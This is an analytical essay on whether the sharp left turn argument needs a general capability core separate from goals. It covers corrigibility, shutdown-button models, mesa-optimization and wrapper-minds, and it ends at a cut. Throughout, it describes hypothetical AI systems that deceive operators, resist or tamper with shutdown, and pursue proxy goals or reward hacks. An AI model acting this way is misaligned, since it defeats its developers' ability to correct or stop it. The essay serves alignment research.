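# Does the sharp left turn argument need a general capability core separable from goals?

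## The sharp left turn argument and where it separates capability from goals

The sharp left turn is a predicted transition in AI development in which a system's capabilities generalize to many new domains but its alignment does not. Capability here means what a system can bring about when it pursues a goal, whatever the goal is. Alignment is how closely the system's goals, and the limits it observes, match what its developers intend. To generalize is to keep working in situations unlike those seen in training, without further training. For example, a system might become expert in bioengineering without having practised it, but no longer obey its developers as it was trained to.

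The prediction comes from two 2022 essays by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in June in *AGI Ruin*, which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) built with present methods would kill everyone. Nate Soares named the prediction the "sharp left turn" soon afterwards in *A central AI alignment problem*.

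Both men describe general capability as a simple structure that training tends to find and that leaves the system's goal open. Whether trained systems are like that is contested. A network might instead hold many narrower skills, each learned together with its own habits about what to do, and then there would be no single faculty to separate from the goals. How much this would weaken the prediction depends on which kind of separation between capability and goals the argument uses, and the two essays use more than one.

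### The transition Soares describes

Soares expects that some team will eventually have a system that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He has in mind something closer to whatever humans have and chimpanzees lack. He grants that the turn could also happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable, but that is not what he means.

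He illustrates the turn with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains its systems in many video games and simulated environments and finds them easy to direct towards objectives described in English. The systems learn to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for keeping their side effects small. They also learn to answer moral dilemmas as well as they answer other questions. When one system takes the turn, its training against convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely carries over to the new domains, but its training to accept shutdown does not. It begins to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators where deception is useful.

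The argument depends almost entirely on the difference between learning to avoid wishful thinking and learning to accept shutdown. Wishful thinking damages a system's plans whatever its goals are, whereas accepting shutdown usually interferes with those plans.

Soares explains the difference with an image from the mathematics of moving systems. An attractor is a state to which many starting points lead, as marbles dropped anywhere in a bowl come to rest at the bottom. Good capabilities, he holds, form something like an attractor well. Many different training scenarios teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie any number of facts about adding and dividing bags of apples. But the well has "a free parameter", namely what the system is optimizing for, and no comparably strong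 well draws that parameter towards what the developers want. (A free parameter is a quantity that the solution to a problem leaves unset. Ask for a straight line through a given point, and the slope is free.)

The structure need not be present in a pure form. Soares remarks that a system can do impressive things without sliding far down the well, since humans beat chimpanzees at an enormous variety of skills but "aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense". Inconsistency in a trained system therefore does not by itself show that the system lacks the structure.

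He also says in advance that good performance on moral questions would not be much evidence either way, because he expects systems to improve on such measures before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his model, and so could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp turn, although he cannot specify those thresholds beforehand. He admits that this is inconvenient in a prediction, and it is a good reason to examine the premises one by one instead of waiting for the event.

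### The premises

Yudkowsky gives the reasons in points 21 to 23 of his list. In point 21, he argues that questions about what the world is like have something close to a single answer. A system with a false belief makes false predictions, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers, step by step, to reduce its errors) corrects the belief. Goals have "unbounded degrees of freedom", and reality does not "hit back" at a goal that fits the training signal on the cases tested but departs from it on a wider range. In point 22, he argues that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated cognitive machines work, and why there is general intelligence and "not just a lot of unrelated special-purpose solutions", but that alignment has no such core. In point 23, he argues that accepting correction conflicts with reasoning about consequences, since a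 robot cannot bring the coffee once it is switched off.

Put together with Soares's essay, this gives the following argument.

1. General capability has a relatively simple core, a single reasoning and planning structure that accounts for competence across many domains. Training on many tasks tends to find it, and it leaves the system's goal open.
2. Reality corrects false beliefs and bad plans wherever they occur.
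3. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that agrees with the developers' intentions in the training cases and departs from them elsewhere.
4. A system with the core has instrumental incentives, that is, reasons to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, and these lead it to override restraints that training put in place.
5. Therefore, once capabilities begin to generalize far, they generalize further than alignment.

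Premises 2 and 3 are claims about which mistakes training penalizes, so one could assess them without looking inside the network. Premise 1 is a claim about internal structure. Premise 4 is too, though less obviously, because an incentive affects only a system that works out what would serve its goal and acts on the result, in the new situation as well as the old. A thermostat, for example, would keep a room at 20 degrees for longer if nobody unplugged it, but it does nothing to stop people from unplugging it.

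Premise 2 has a weak reading, that training penalizes false beliefs wherever it encounters them, and a strong reading, that training thereby improves a general faculty for forming beliefs. Only the weak reading is independent of premise 1. Yudkowsky's point 21 is about training pressure, but it also makes a structural assumption. He says that when gradient descent fixes a broken way of forming beliefs, the fix "can easily cohere with all the other predictive stuff", which assumes that the system's beliefs pass through shared machinery, so that a fix made in one domain helps in others. If a network had a separate predictor for each domain, training would still penalize errors in every domain it covered, but correcting one predictor would do little for the others and nothing for a domain that training never reached.

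Steven Byrnes, in his review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), restates the same asymmetry but assumes less about what is inside a network. He describes scientific progress as a loop of generating ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and building on them. The loop that worked for seventeenth-century physics works for biotechnology now because the universe provides unlimited ground truth about which ideas are true and which plans succeed. However, it provides none about what is good. A system that ran this loop by itself would keep creating options that did not exist during its training, so its goals would have to guide choices on which it had never received feedback. Byrnes allows that a group of collaborating AIs could run the loop together, as a building full of mathematicians can, so the "core" in his version might be a way of working rather than a component of the network.

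Byrnes also reports the opposite case, which he credits to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope and which targets premise 3. People generally find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. So if developers can impart preferences to a system at all, they can impart preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do, and alignment would generalize further than capability. Pessimists respond by asking what kind of obedience the system has learned, and whether it would survive several changes in the system's concepts and options. Yudkowsky also replies that the training signal is flawed from the start. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, which a system would learn if it learned their judgements faithfully, and a system can also earn the raters' approval by deceiving them.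 Neither reply refutes the objection. They change premise 3 from a claim about goals in general to a claim about how well particular training methods convey goals, which experiments can help test.

### What the prediction adds to the premises

The prediction includes more than the asymmetry that follows from the premises. One breakdown used among alignment researchers divides it into three claims. Claim 1 is that an AI system's capabilities will generalize to many domains that nobody optimized it for, without tuning for each. Two optional additions would make this more dangerous. Capabilities in different domains would all generalize at the same time (1a), and they would do so in a discrete jump rather than gradually (1b). Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that worked earlier will fail during the transition. Claim 3 is that humans will be unable to intervene, either because the change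 happens too fast for them to notice or because they notice but cannot make progress in time.

In this breakdown, claim 1 depends on a core of general intelligence, meaning a maximally effective way of updating beliefs and selecting actions. The account of what this core consists of is explicitly speculative, and expected utility maximization is one candidate. Claim 2 depends on there being no core for alignment. Yudkowsky's point 15 is that fast capability gains may break, at roughly the same time, many of the properties that alignment depends on. This supports claim 1a and partly supports 1b.

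However, some of the mechanisms that could make claim 1 true do not obviously need a core, because a collection of narrow skills could benefit from them. A system might acquire a lasting memory, so that its knowledge grows while it runs. It might write notes to itself and learn from them faster than it learns from training, or come to understand its own situation well enough to use skills it already had.

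The sharp left turn is a special case of a more widely shared account of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe. That broader account relies on claims 1 and 3 but not on 1a, 1b or the strong form of claim 2, though it probably needs a weaker version in which alignment techniques fail in some way on more powerful systems. Someone can therefore reject the sudden and simultaneous leap, the most distinctive part of the prediction, and still think most of the danger is real.

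### Four kinds of separation

The weakest kind of separability is separability in principle, which means that for nearly any goal, a highly capable system with that goal could exist. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis and wrote that more or less any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or ...". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word. One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

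Yudkowsky takes the orthogonality thesis for granted at the head of his list, but it gives the sharp left turn argument little support, because it is only about which systems are possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. He also thinks a simple goal would be easier to build in than human-like values, so even by his account possible goals are not equally likely. The possibility of a superintelligence that wants to count grains of sand does not show that a system's intelligence gives no information about what it wants, though the word "orthogonal" can lead people to read the thesis as that statistical claim.

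Separability in operation is a stronger condition. It means that one can replace the goal in a running system while its abilities stay intact. For example, a driver can enter a new destination in a car's navigation device without changing its map or route-finding. For an AI, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a button that switches the system from one utility function, U1, to another, U2. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much the system prefers them.) The description comes from the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), parts of which the post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints.

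Training corrects errors of belief and planning more widely than errors of goal, but the trained system may still have no separate parts for capability and goals. For example, a coding assistant might believe that a certain function returns a list when it returns a number. Its programs crash in every project that uses the function, and training soon removes the belief. Now suppose the assistant aims to pass the tests rather than to write software that works. As long as the tests are good, the two aims lead to the same programs, and training has nothing to correct.

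The last kind is separability after reflection, in which a disordered system revises itself until it is organized around a definite goal. People do this on a small scale. Someone with many half-kept ambitions might decide that their children come first, and reorganize work, money and friendships accordingly. An AI that could edit its own instructions or direct its own further training might do the same more thoroughly, even if its goals were not separable at the start.

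One of these kinds of separability can hold without another. A brilliant sand-counter and a brilliant physician could both exist with no way of turning either into the other. Capability and goals would then be separable in principle but not in operation. Training could also put unequal pressure on skills and aims in a system where the two are thoroughly mixed.

The argument does not need a system whose goal can be changed after training, like the destination in the navigation device, though Soares's phrase "free parameter" may suggest one. The goal can vary across the possible results of training and still be fixed in each of them. Premise 1 requires only that training could have produced much the same reasoning machinery with a different goal, and that nothing in the machinery made the intended goal the likely one. This is stronger than the orthogonality thesis, because it concerns what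 training finds and not merely what could exist. It is weaker than the claim that a trained system's goal can be changed without affecting its abilities. Yudkowsky and Soares in fact expect an advanced system to resist attempts to change its goal. An experiment that failed to swap a model's goals without harming its abilities would count against the navigation picture, but it would only weaken premise 1, not refute it.

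### The rival picture

The alternative to a core is an entangled bundle of many context-specific skills, each learned together with its own tendencies about what to do. Such a system might have learned to write software along with a habit of running the tests before it reports success, and to handle customer complaints along with a habit of conceding small sums and refusing large ones. It may have no ultimate goal beyond these habits. When it does well in a new domain, it does so because the domain resembles some old ones, and the old tendencies carry over with the skills.

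Yudkowsky contrasts his core with "unrelated special-purpose solutions", a description that covers only ability. In the bundle, each ability also comes with its own tendencies about what to do.

The bundle view also claims more than that motives are messy. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* Joe Carlsmith describes the worry that contemporary training produces AIs moved by a "complex tangle of strange, inhuman drives/heuristics" which happen to earn reward in training but would turn catastrophic in more powerful systems or on unfamiliar inputs. He places this worry at the centre of Yudkowsky and Soares's case in their 2025 book. So the proponents accept that motives are tangled, but deny that ability is tangled in the same way. A unified reasoner could have a messy set of drives, so finding that a model's motives are messy does not distinguish this possibility from the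 bundle view. Finding that its skills are messy would be better evidence, and the best evidence would show whether skills carry their tendencies with them into new settings.

For the bundle, premise 1 is false and premise 3 is unaffected. Premise 4 is also weakened, because it is unclear what part of the system would detect that a restraint blocked the system's goals and override it.

### Why the core is not neutral about correction

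Yudkowsky does not think the core is indifferent to goals, although the description so far suggests that it is. He says so in his discussion of corrigibility, which is a system's readiness to let its developers correct it or shut it down.

The term "corrigible" comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which sets at least four requirements for such a system. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off; it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers; it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them; and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to resist these requirements. Bostrom's earlier instrumental convergence thesis holds more generally that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals,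 so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include continuing to exist and keeping one's present goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve its goals later if it still has them. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, another page of the online resources for the 2025 book, illustrates this with a pill that would make you want to murder people. The fact that your future self would enjoy the murders is no reason to take it.

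Bostrom's argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend some way into the future. He also lists cases in which an agent would willingly change its own goals, for instance to become a partner that others can trust, or because it has a final goal about what sort of agent to be. These cases are exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their goals, and they do not show how to build a system that accepts correction.

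Soares and colleagues looked for such a method in a small formal model. The agent acts once, then sees whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, then acts again. The natural proposal is to score ordinary work if nobody presses the button and to give a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose that the agent's honest first action is worth *v* when nobody presses, and that the programmers then press with probability *p*. The expected score is (1 − *p*)*v* + *pc*. Suppose too that the agent could mislead the programmers, at a cost *k* to its ordinary work, and so lower the probability of a press by *d*. That scores (1 − *p* + *d*)(*v* − *k*) + (*p* − *d*)*c*, which is the larger of the two whenever

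*c* < *v* − *k* − (1 − *p*)*k*/*d*.

If the payoff *c* is too high, the agent does better by provoking someone to press the button. Assuming this takes the same effort as preventing a press and has an equal and opposite effect, it happens whenever *c* > *v* − *k* + (1 − *p*)*k*/*d*. If *v* = 100, *k* = 1, *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, the agent leaves the button alone only when *c* is between 97.75 and 100.25. If tampering is a hundred times easier, with *k* = 0.01, the range shrinks to between 99.9775 and 100.0025. Tampering will probably become easier as systems become more capable, so the margin for error will shrink at about the time it begins to matter.

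Setting *c* exactly equal to the value of ordinary work makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, but only for a moment. Yudkowsky and Soares explain, in text reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, that any setback lowers the value the agent expects from its work, so it then prefers shutdown. The 2015 paper ends without finding a proposal that meets all the requirements.

In point 24, Yudkowsky compares teaching a general intelligence to accept correction with getting an arithmetic system to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The system has practised on arithmetic problems until its machinery reflects their common structure. Training might get it to make the exception on familiar problems, but the exception would very likely break on new problems far from the training cases. He contrasts this with giving a system an opinion on something "the core was previously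 neutral on".

If the core pushes against deference, goals are not an entirely free parameter, because a system that pursues its developers' aims while remaining open to correction is harder to reach than one that pursues the same aims and resists correction. The parameter could instead be read as covering only outcomes, such as paperclips or cured diseases, with deference treated as a limit on how a system may pursue them. That seems the fairest reading of both essays. But alignment also includes the limits a system keeps to, so on this reading the core is neutral about which outcomes a system pursues but still pushes against deference. The argument then depends on capability and goals interacting in that particular direction, rather than on their being independent.

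According to a participant in the online discussion *I'm sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility probably does have a core, and that it is less complex than the whole of human value. He reportedly also thinks that supervised learning from human-labelled data is liable to miss this core, because deference is such an unnatural way to think. If this account is right, his denial in point 22 that alignment has a simple core is best read as a claim about what training finds.

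*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a formal answer to the arithmetic comparison. It constructs a corrigible version of any goal that does not value preventing updates for its own sake. The construction uses Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state, choosing actions and collecting rewards. First, with each action, the agent can accept or reject changes to its goal without losing reward, so it has no reason to give up reward to block them by other means. Then each action gets a new reward, equal to the long-run value it would have under the old goal if the agent rejected changes, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Finally, the agent cares only about the immediate reward, so it has no stake in keeping its goal.

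Suppose working normally while rejecting changes is worth 10 under the old goal, and unplugging the off-switch reduces that to 9. Under the new reward, working normally while *accepting* changes scores 10 plus the bonus, more than any alternative, so the agent does the same work as before and leaves the switch alone. Hudson proves that performance up to the first update signal is no worse, given a condition on how the environment responds to the agent's goal. Two experiments in small simulated grids produced the intended behaviour.

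If the proof holds, competence and deference do not contradict each other in the way that 222 + 222 and 555 do. Yudkowsky could accept this with little change to his argument, since he says at the outset that none of the difficulties on his list is impossible to solve in principle. His claim is about what training is likely to produce and what lasts once the system meets new problems, which an existence proof with toy experiments does not settle. Hudson's construction is also limited, because it discourages blocking an update only if blocking leaves the agent worse off. The safe range for *c* in the 2015 model disappeared in the same case, when the agent could tamper without penalty.

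The two halves of the argument also imply different failures. If only premise 3 were true, goals would go astray outside the training cases in no particular direction, some of them harmlessly. If premise 4 is also true, they go astray in a common direction, towards self-preservation and resistance to correction, whatever the goal is. Soares keeps both claims in his later summary, where he writes that alignment fails to generalize at the turn and that the turn also breaks alignment properties the system already had. By 2025 he and Yudkowsky had gone further. In passages reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, they write that the thoughts that solve a hard technical problem are the same type as those that find a way around the programmers' constraints, and that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible is likely to break its capability, its corrigibility,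 or both.

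## Theory: whether training produces a general capability core

Imagine a small maze in which an agent starts at S. Left leads to A, where the run ends. Right leads to a junction, J, from which the agent can go forward to B, where the run also ends, or back to S. Reaching the rewarded end is worth 1, and every extra step on the way multiplies that value by 0.9. Three agents learn the maze while the reward is at A, exploring enough to try every move. Then the developers move the reward to B and tell the agents.

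One agent is a planner that keeps its map of the maze separate from its record of rewards and recalculates its route at every step. It switches immediately because going right from S is now worth 0.9 and going left is worth nothing.

Another agent has only stored habits, which are to go left at S and back at J. No part of it represents the reward, so it keeps going left despite the news until further training changes the habit.

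Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that lies between these two. It values each action by the formula

*Q* = *ψ* · *w*.

Here *Q* is the discounted reward the agent expects if it takes the action and then follows its usual policy (its rule for choosing actions). The successor features, *ψ*, give how much of each relevant event the agent expects along the way, with later events discounted. The weights, *w*, give the reward for each event. In the maze, the events are arriving at A and arriving at B, so moving the reward from A to B changes *w* from (1, 0) to (0, 1) but does not change *ψ*.

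This works at J, where going forward has *ψ* = (0, 1) and going back has *ψ* = (0.9, 0), so under the new weights forward scores 1 and back scores 0. But it fails at S, where going left has *ψ* = (1, 0) and going right has *ψ* = (0.81, 0), so both moves score 0 under the new weights. Going right has that *ψ* because the agent learned it assuming that at J it would turn round and head for A, as it used to.

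| Agent | At S, after the reward moves | At J, after the reward moves |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | right (0.9 against 0) | forward (1 against 0.81) |
| Stored habits | left | back |
| Successor features | no preference (0 against 0) | forward (1 against 0) |

The agent can correct this by recalculating *ψ* for its new behaviour at J, after which going right from S scores 0.9. As a remedy, Barreto and colleagues propose a library of policies, each with its own *ψ*. The agent gives each action the best score it gets from any policy in the library. They prove that the agent then does at least as well as each of those policies, provided its estimates are exact. If the agent had also trained on B, and the developers then set the rewards to 0.5 at A and 1 at B, it would correctly go right, even though it had never met that combination. It still could not account for a new reward for visiting J,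 because visiting J is not one of the two events on its list.

Separability in operation, the ability to replace a goal while skills stay intact, therefore comes in degrees. An agent can adapt to some new goals immediately, need a little practice for others, and have to learn from scratch for the rest.

### Why training might build a planner

The planner is a small version of the core that Soares and Yudkowsky describe, because its map and route-finding work equally well for any reward. But a programmer gave it that structure, and the sharp left turn argument depends on ordinary training producing something similar.

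Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when that would happen. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on a system's internal structure rather than its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A trained network could be a collection of tuned rules of thumb, or it could itself be an optimizer, which they call a mesa-optimizer.

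They expect varied tasks to favour the optimizer, and they give a simple model of why. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Bits that training spends on tuning behaviour directly have to be divided among the *N* situations. Alternatively, training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in whatever situation the system meets. Each situation then gets

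(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

For example, suppose *P* is 10,000 and a search procedure of strength *x* takes *x*² bits. With 20 situations, the best choice is *x* = 10, and search supplies 10 of the 505 bits that each situation gets. With 100 situations, the best choice is *x* = 50, and search supplies 50 of the 125 bits. With 200 situations, the best choice is *x* = 100, which uses all 10,000 bits for search.

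Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most important one here is that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. This rules out the resemblance between old and new domains that lets an entangled bundle work in new ones. If a policy tuned for one situation partly works in ninety others, tuning is much less wasteful and the pressure towards search is weaker.

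Their other argument is about compression. A list of the turns that solve one long maze may be longer than a general method for solving mazes. If training favours short solutions, it might produce a system that can solve every maze even though it was trained on only one.

John Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, restates the compression argument in terms of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. Ivan Vendrov objected in the comments that standard training favours small parameter values, which is not the same as favouring short programs. He added that if most parameters were free, one could shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten to a hundred, but in practice performance drops sharply after about a factor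 of two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two preferences may be nearly equivalent mathematically, and that the free directions need not line up with individual parameters, so the number of parameters one can delete may understate the freedom. The compression argument is plausible, but it depends on what kind of simplicity training rewards, which is unsettled.

Other pressures work against search. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. Searching also takes time when the system runs. They expected that if developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it, as was usual in 2019, training would do most of the optimization and leave a network of tuned rules. They also expected the ability to save and recall intermediate results to favour search,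 because it gives a system longer to finish a calculation. Current reasoning models have some of that ability, since they write out many intermediate steps and read them back before answering, so the lack of it is a smaller obstacle to search than it was in 2019.

The same paper describes the kind of failure at issue in the sharp left turn. An agent trains in mazes where all the doors are red and gets a reward for reaching a door. It might learn to reach doors or to reach red things. If it learned to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors and red furniture it would steer expertly to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues assume that an internal search has enough structure to give a system a coherent objective like this, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

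### Search that accepts any goal

Wentworth argues that neither people nor good algorithms search by listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is how many sceptics about learned search picture it. Listing every plan is unworkable for long plans, since ten options at each of twelve steps make a trillion plans. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store notices that their calendar is nearly full, so they settle the time first. They choose the end of the day because the frozen food has to go straight home, and they leave the location for later because there are a dozen shops.

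He defines general-purpose search as a procedure that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, such a procedure first looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento or Portland, which it can do by running itself again with different endpoints. A procedure that could only find routes to Seattle couldn't plan the leg to Sacramento. Systems that break problems into parts therefore benefit from a planner that accepts any goal, even if they pursue only one large goal.

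This gives a specific reason for the "free parameter" in Soares's essay. Wentworth adds that useful rules of thumb tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. When time is scarce, for example, finding a free slot first is a good way to plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday. A planner could collect many such rules without becoming tied to a particular goal.

However, the argument concerns only the subgoals that a system passes to its planner, not where its larger aims come from. Those aims could come from a single stored objective or from a hundred separate habits that each call on the planner when triggered, and Premise 1 is compatible with either.

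Vendrov thought that the pull towards recursive search would be strong only in networks that feed their own results back into themselves. Ordinary transformers, the design behind current language models, do not do this within a single pass. But he wrote that the post had moved him substantially towards expecting such search. *Searching for Search* raises the more basic problem that nobody has a good account of what "search" would be inside a network. Familiar examples, such as chess programs that examine a tree of moves, may be a small and unrepresentative part of what is possible. This weakens confident predictions that training will find search, but it also means that a network with no recognizable tree could still contain a general planner.

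Wentworth also suggests how the transition could be sudden. A system might learn many general rules of thumb before it had a procedure for applying them to arbitrary goals. If training then produced that procedure, the system's abilities could improve quickly in many domains at once. This could explain the jump Soares predicts, though Wentworth doesn't estimate how likely this sequence is.

### Whether varied training also fixes the goal

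Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the same post, gave another reason to expect general search. Agents keep facing problems they cannot have memorized, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work out an answer survive.

Some researchers extend this reasoning and conclude that varied training would also give the planner a single goal. They call the result a wrapper-mind, meaning a general problem-solver attached to one fixed measure of value. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist (2022) had already argued against the idea that advanced minds would take this form.

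The defence of wrapper-minds starts from the premise that an agent has limited memory, so it cannot store a rule for every situation in a sufficiently varied environment. It therefore needs machinery that invents new rules as it goes. Training will strengthen that machinery only when the rules it invents lead to reward. Any substitute aim, such as reaching red things, will conflict with the rewarded aim in some environment, and training will then correct it. Some environments will also have so few resources that an agent with side interests fails. Over time, training should push the agent towards representing the rewarded aim explicitly and caring about nothing else.

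If this is right, it supports the core but makes the goal much less free. The variety that would produce a general planner would also drive its goal towards whatever training rewards, and premise 3 would get weaker as training got broader. (The rewarded aim could still differ from what the developers want, as Yudkowsky's point about the errors of human raters implies.)

Critics answer that an agent can earn the same reward whether it wants the rewarded aim or wants something else and understands what is being rewarded. More varied training might improve the agent's knowledge of the aim without changing its own goal. Defenders respond that an agent that always acts on the rewarded aim has in effect adopted it, and that broader training leaves fewer situations in which it would stop. The critics reply that the supply of new situations is practically unlimited, and that the problem arises in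 those that training has not covered.

They also observe that an agent's own choices help determine what it gets trained on, because a reward can correct only behaviour that the agent tries. For example, a boat in a racing game might happen to circle in a lagoon and score points there, which reinforces the circling. The boat then seldom crosses the finish line, so training has few chances to reward finishing.

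These replies are convincing objections to the claim that varied training must determine the AI's goal, but they succeed by restoring premise 3. Some of the clearest reasons why reward might fail to instil the intended goal come from people who doubt that advanced AI will have one tidy goal.

### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that competent agents must contain a world model, which is at least part of what a general capability core would contain. A world model here is an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action in each state is to lead to each next state.

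The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities do not change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent receives a goal as input, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its policy is deterministic. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals it contains. The agent counts as competent if its chance of success on every goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − *δ* times the best achievable chance. With *δ* = 0.1, it must succeed at least 72% of the time where a perfect agent would succeed 80% of the time.

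An experimenter can work out the transition probabilities from the choices of any such agent, without looking inside it, by offering it something like a series of bets. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes, but the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter tells the agent to push the door 99 times and gives it an either-or goal of having the door open at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is small, a competent agent tries for more than *r*. As *r* rises, the agent eventually switches, and its actions show when. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings, which is 30, and this puts the probability between 0.30 and 0.31. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat early or late, so its choices give a wider range.

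If *p* is the true probability and *p̂* the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √[2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For *p* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 10,000. Even an agent with *δ* = 0.9, which only has to reach a tenth of the best achievable success rate, has an error of at most about 0.02 at depth 10,000. An agent that can pursue very long goals, even poorly, must therefore have learned a lot about its environment. Rare events are an exception, because an agent can do well with only rough estimates of their probabilities.

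Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The average error was still low, and it fell as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. If every goal concerns only the next state, an agent can act perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about how likely each outcome is. For example, to open a door, it has to know which button is most likely to work, but not how likely that button is to work.

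This result counts against the most extreme version of the bundle, in which a system handles long and varied goals with no general knowledge of its surroundings. The proof uses only a small set of simple goals, but an agent competent at those has enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal in the same environment. So the knowledge an agent uses for one goal can also be used for others, as premise 1 requires.

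But the theorem is about what information a system contains, not how the system organizes it. The probabilities could be spread across a thousand separate rules and still be recoverable from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The theorem also doesn't show that a trained system's own goals are separable from its knowledge, because it assumes an agent that takes goals as inputs. A coding assistant partly fits this description. Users can give it almost any programming task, but they don't supply its tendency to refuse to write malware. The theorem doesn't show where that tendency resides or what would happen to it if the assistant became more capable.

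The theorem also covers new goals in a familiar environment, whereas the sharp left turn involves new domains. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge, including of what causes what. The theorem's restriction to fully observed environments may matter less in future, because a 2026 follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to settings where the agent sees only part of the state.

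### The cost of keeping goals separate

Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that there is good reason to expect training not to produce a planner like the one in the maze. A system that could switch between arbitrary goals while running would need a separate world model, planner and reward function. Such systems exist, but planning from scratch at every step takes a great deal of computation. A system uses less computation if it does the work once, during training, and stores the results as habits or as estimates of how good each action is. These estimates depend on the reward, so a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another.

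Knowledge can become specialized too. A network trained only to earn one reward learns only what matters for that reward. If the reward changes, the network can't use information it never learned. To be fully flexible, it would have to learn and keep facts that might matter for any of a very large number of possible goals. Millidge therefore treats the separation of goals from abilities as one end of a trade-off, and thinks that both people and powerful neural networks lie somewhere between the two ends.

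Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. But premise 1 is about which minds training tends to produce, and that depends partly on the resources each mind requires.

Wentworth's earlier points are a better reply. If most rules of thumb suit an environment rather than a goal, a system can specialize in its environment without committing to a goal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also limits how much a broadly competent agent can fail to learn about its environment. A system trained on one narrow reward can ignore whatever does not affect that reward, but one that handles long and varied goals has already learned most of what a new goal would require. Millidge's argument is therefore strongest for narrow systems and weakens as training covers more goals. It keeps some force even then, because a system can have both knowledge that is useful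 for any goal and habits that suit only a few.

Another reply to Millidge concerns foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data. They learn from text by people with many different aims, so they can pursue almost any goal a person might plausibly have. That range is still limited, and it is unclear how much of it remains after developers train a model further by reinforcement on the outcomes of its actions.

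One commenter concluded from the same argument that entanglement between goals and abilities is reassuring only if the goals are good. If abilities come with the goals that training made useful, it will be easy to give a system trained to chat the goal of friendly conversation, and easy to give one trained to win long strategic games the goal of gaining power. Alignment might then become harder as developers train systems to plan over longer periods.

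### Minds without a single goal

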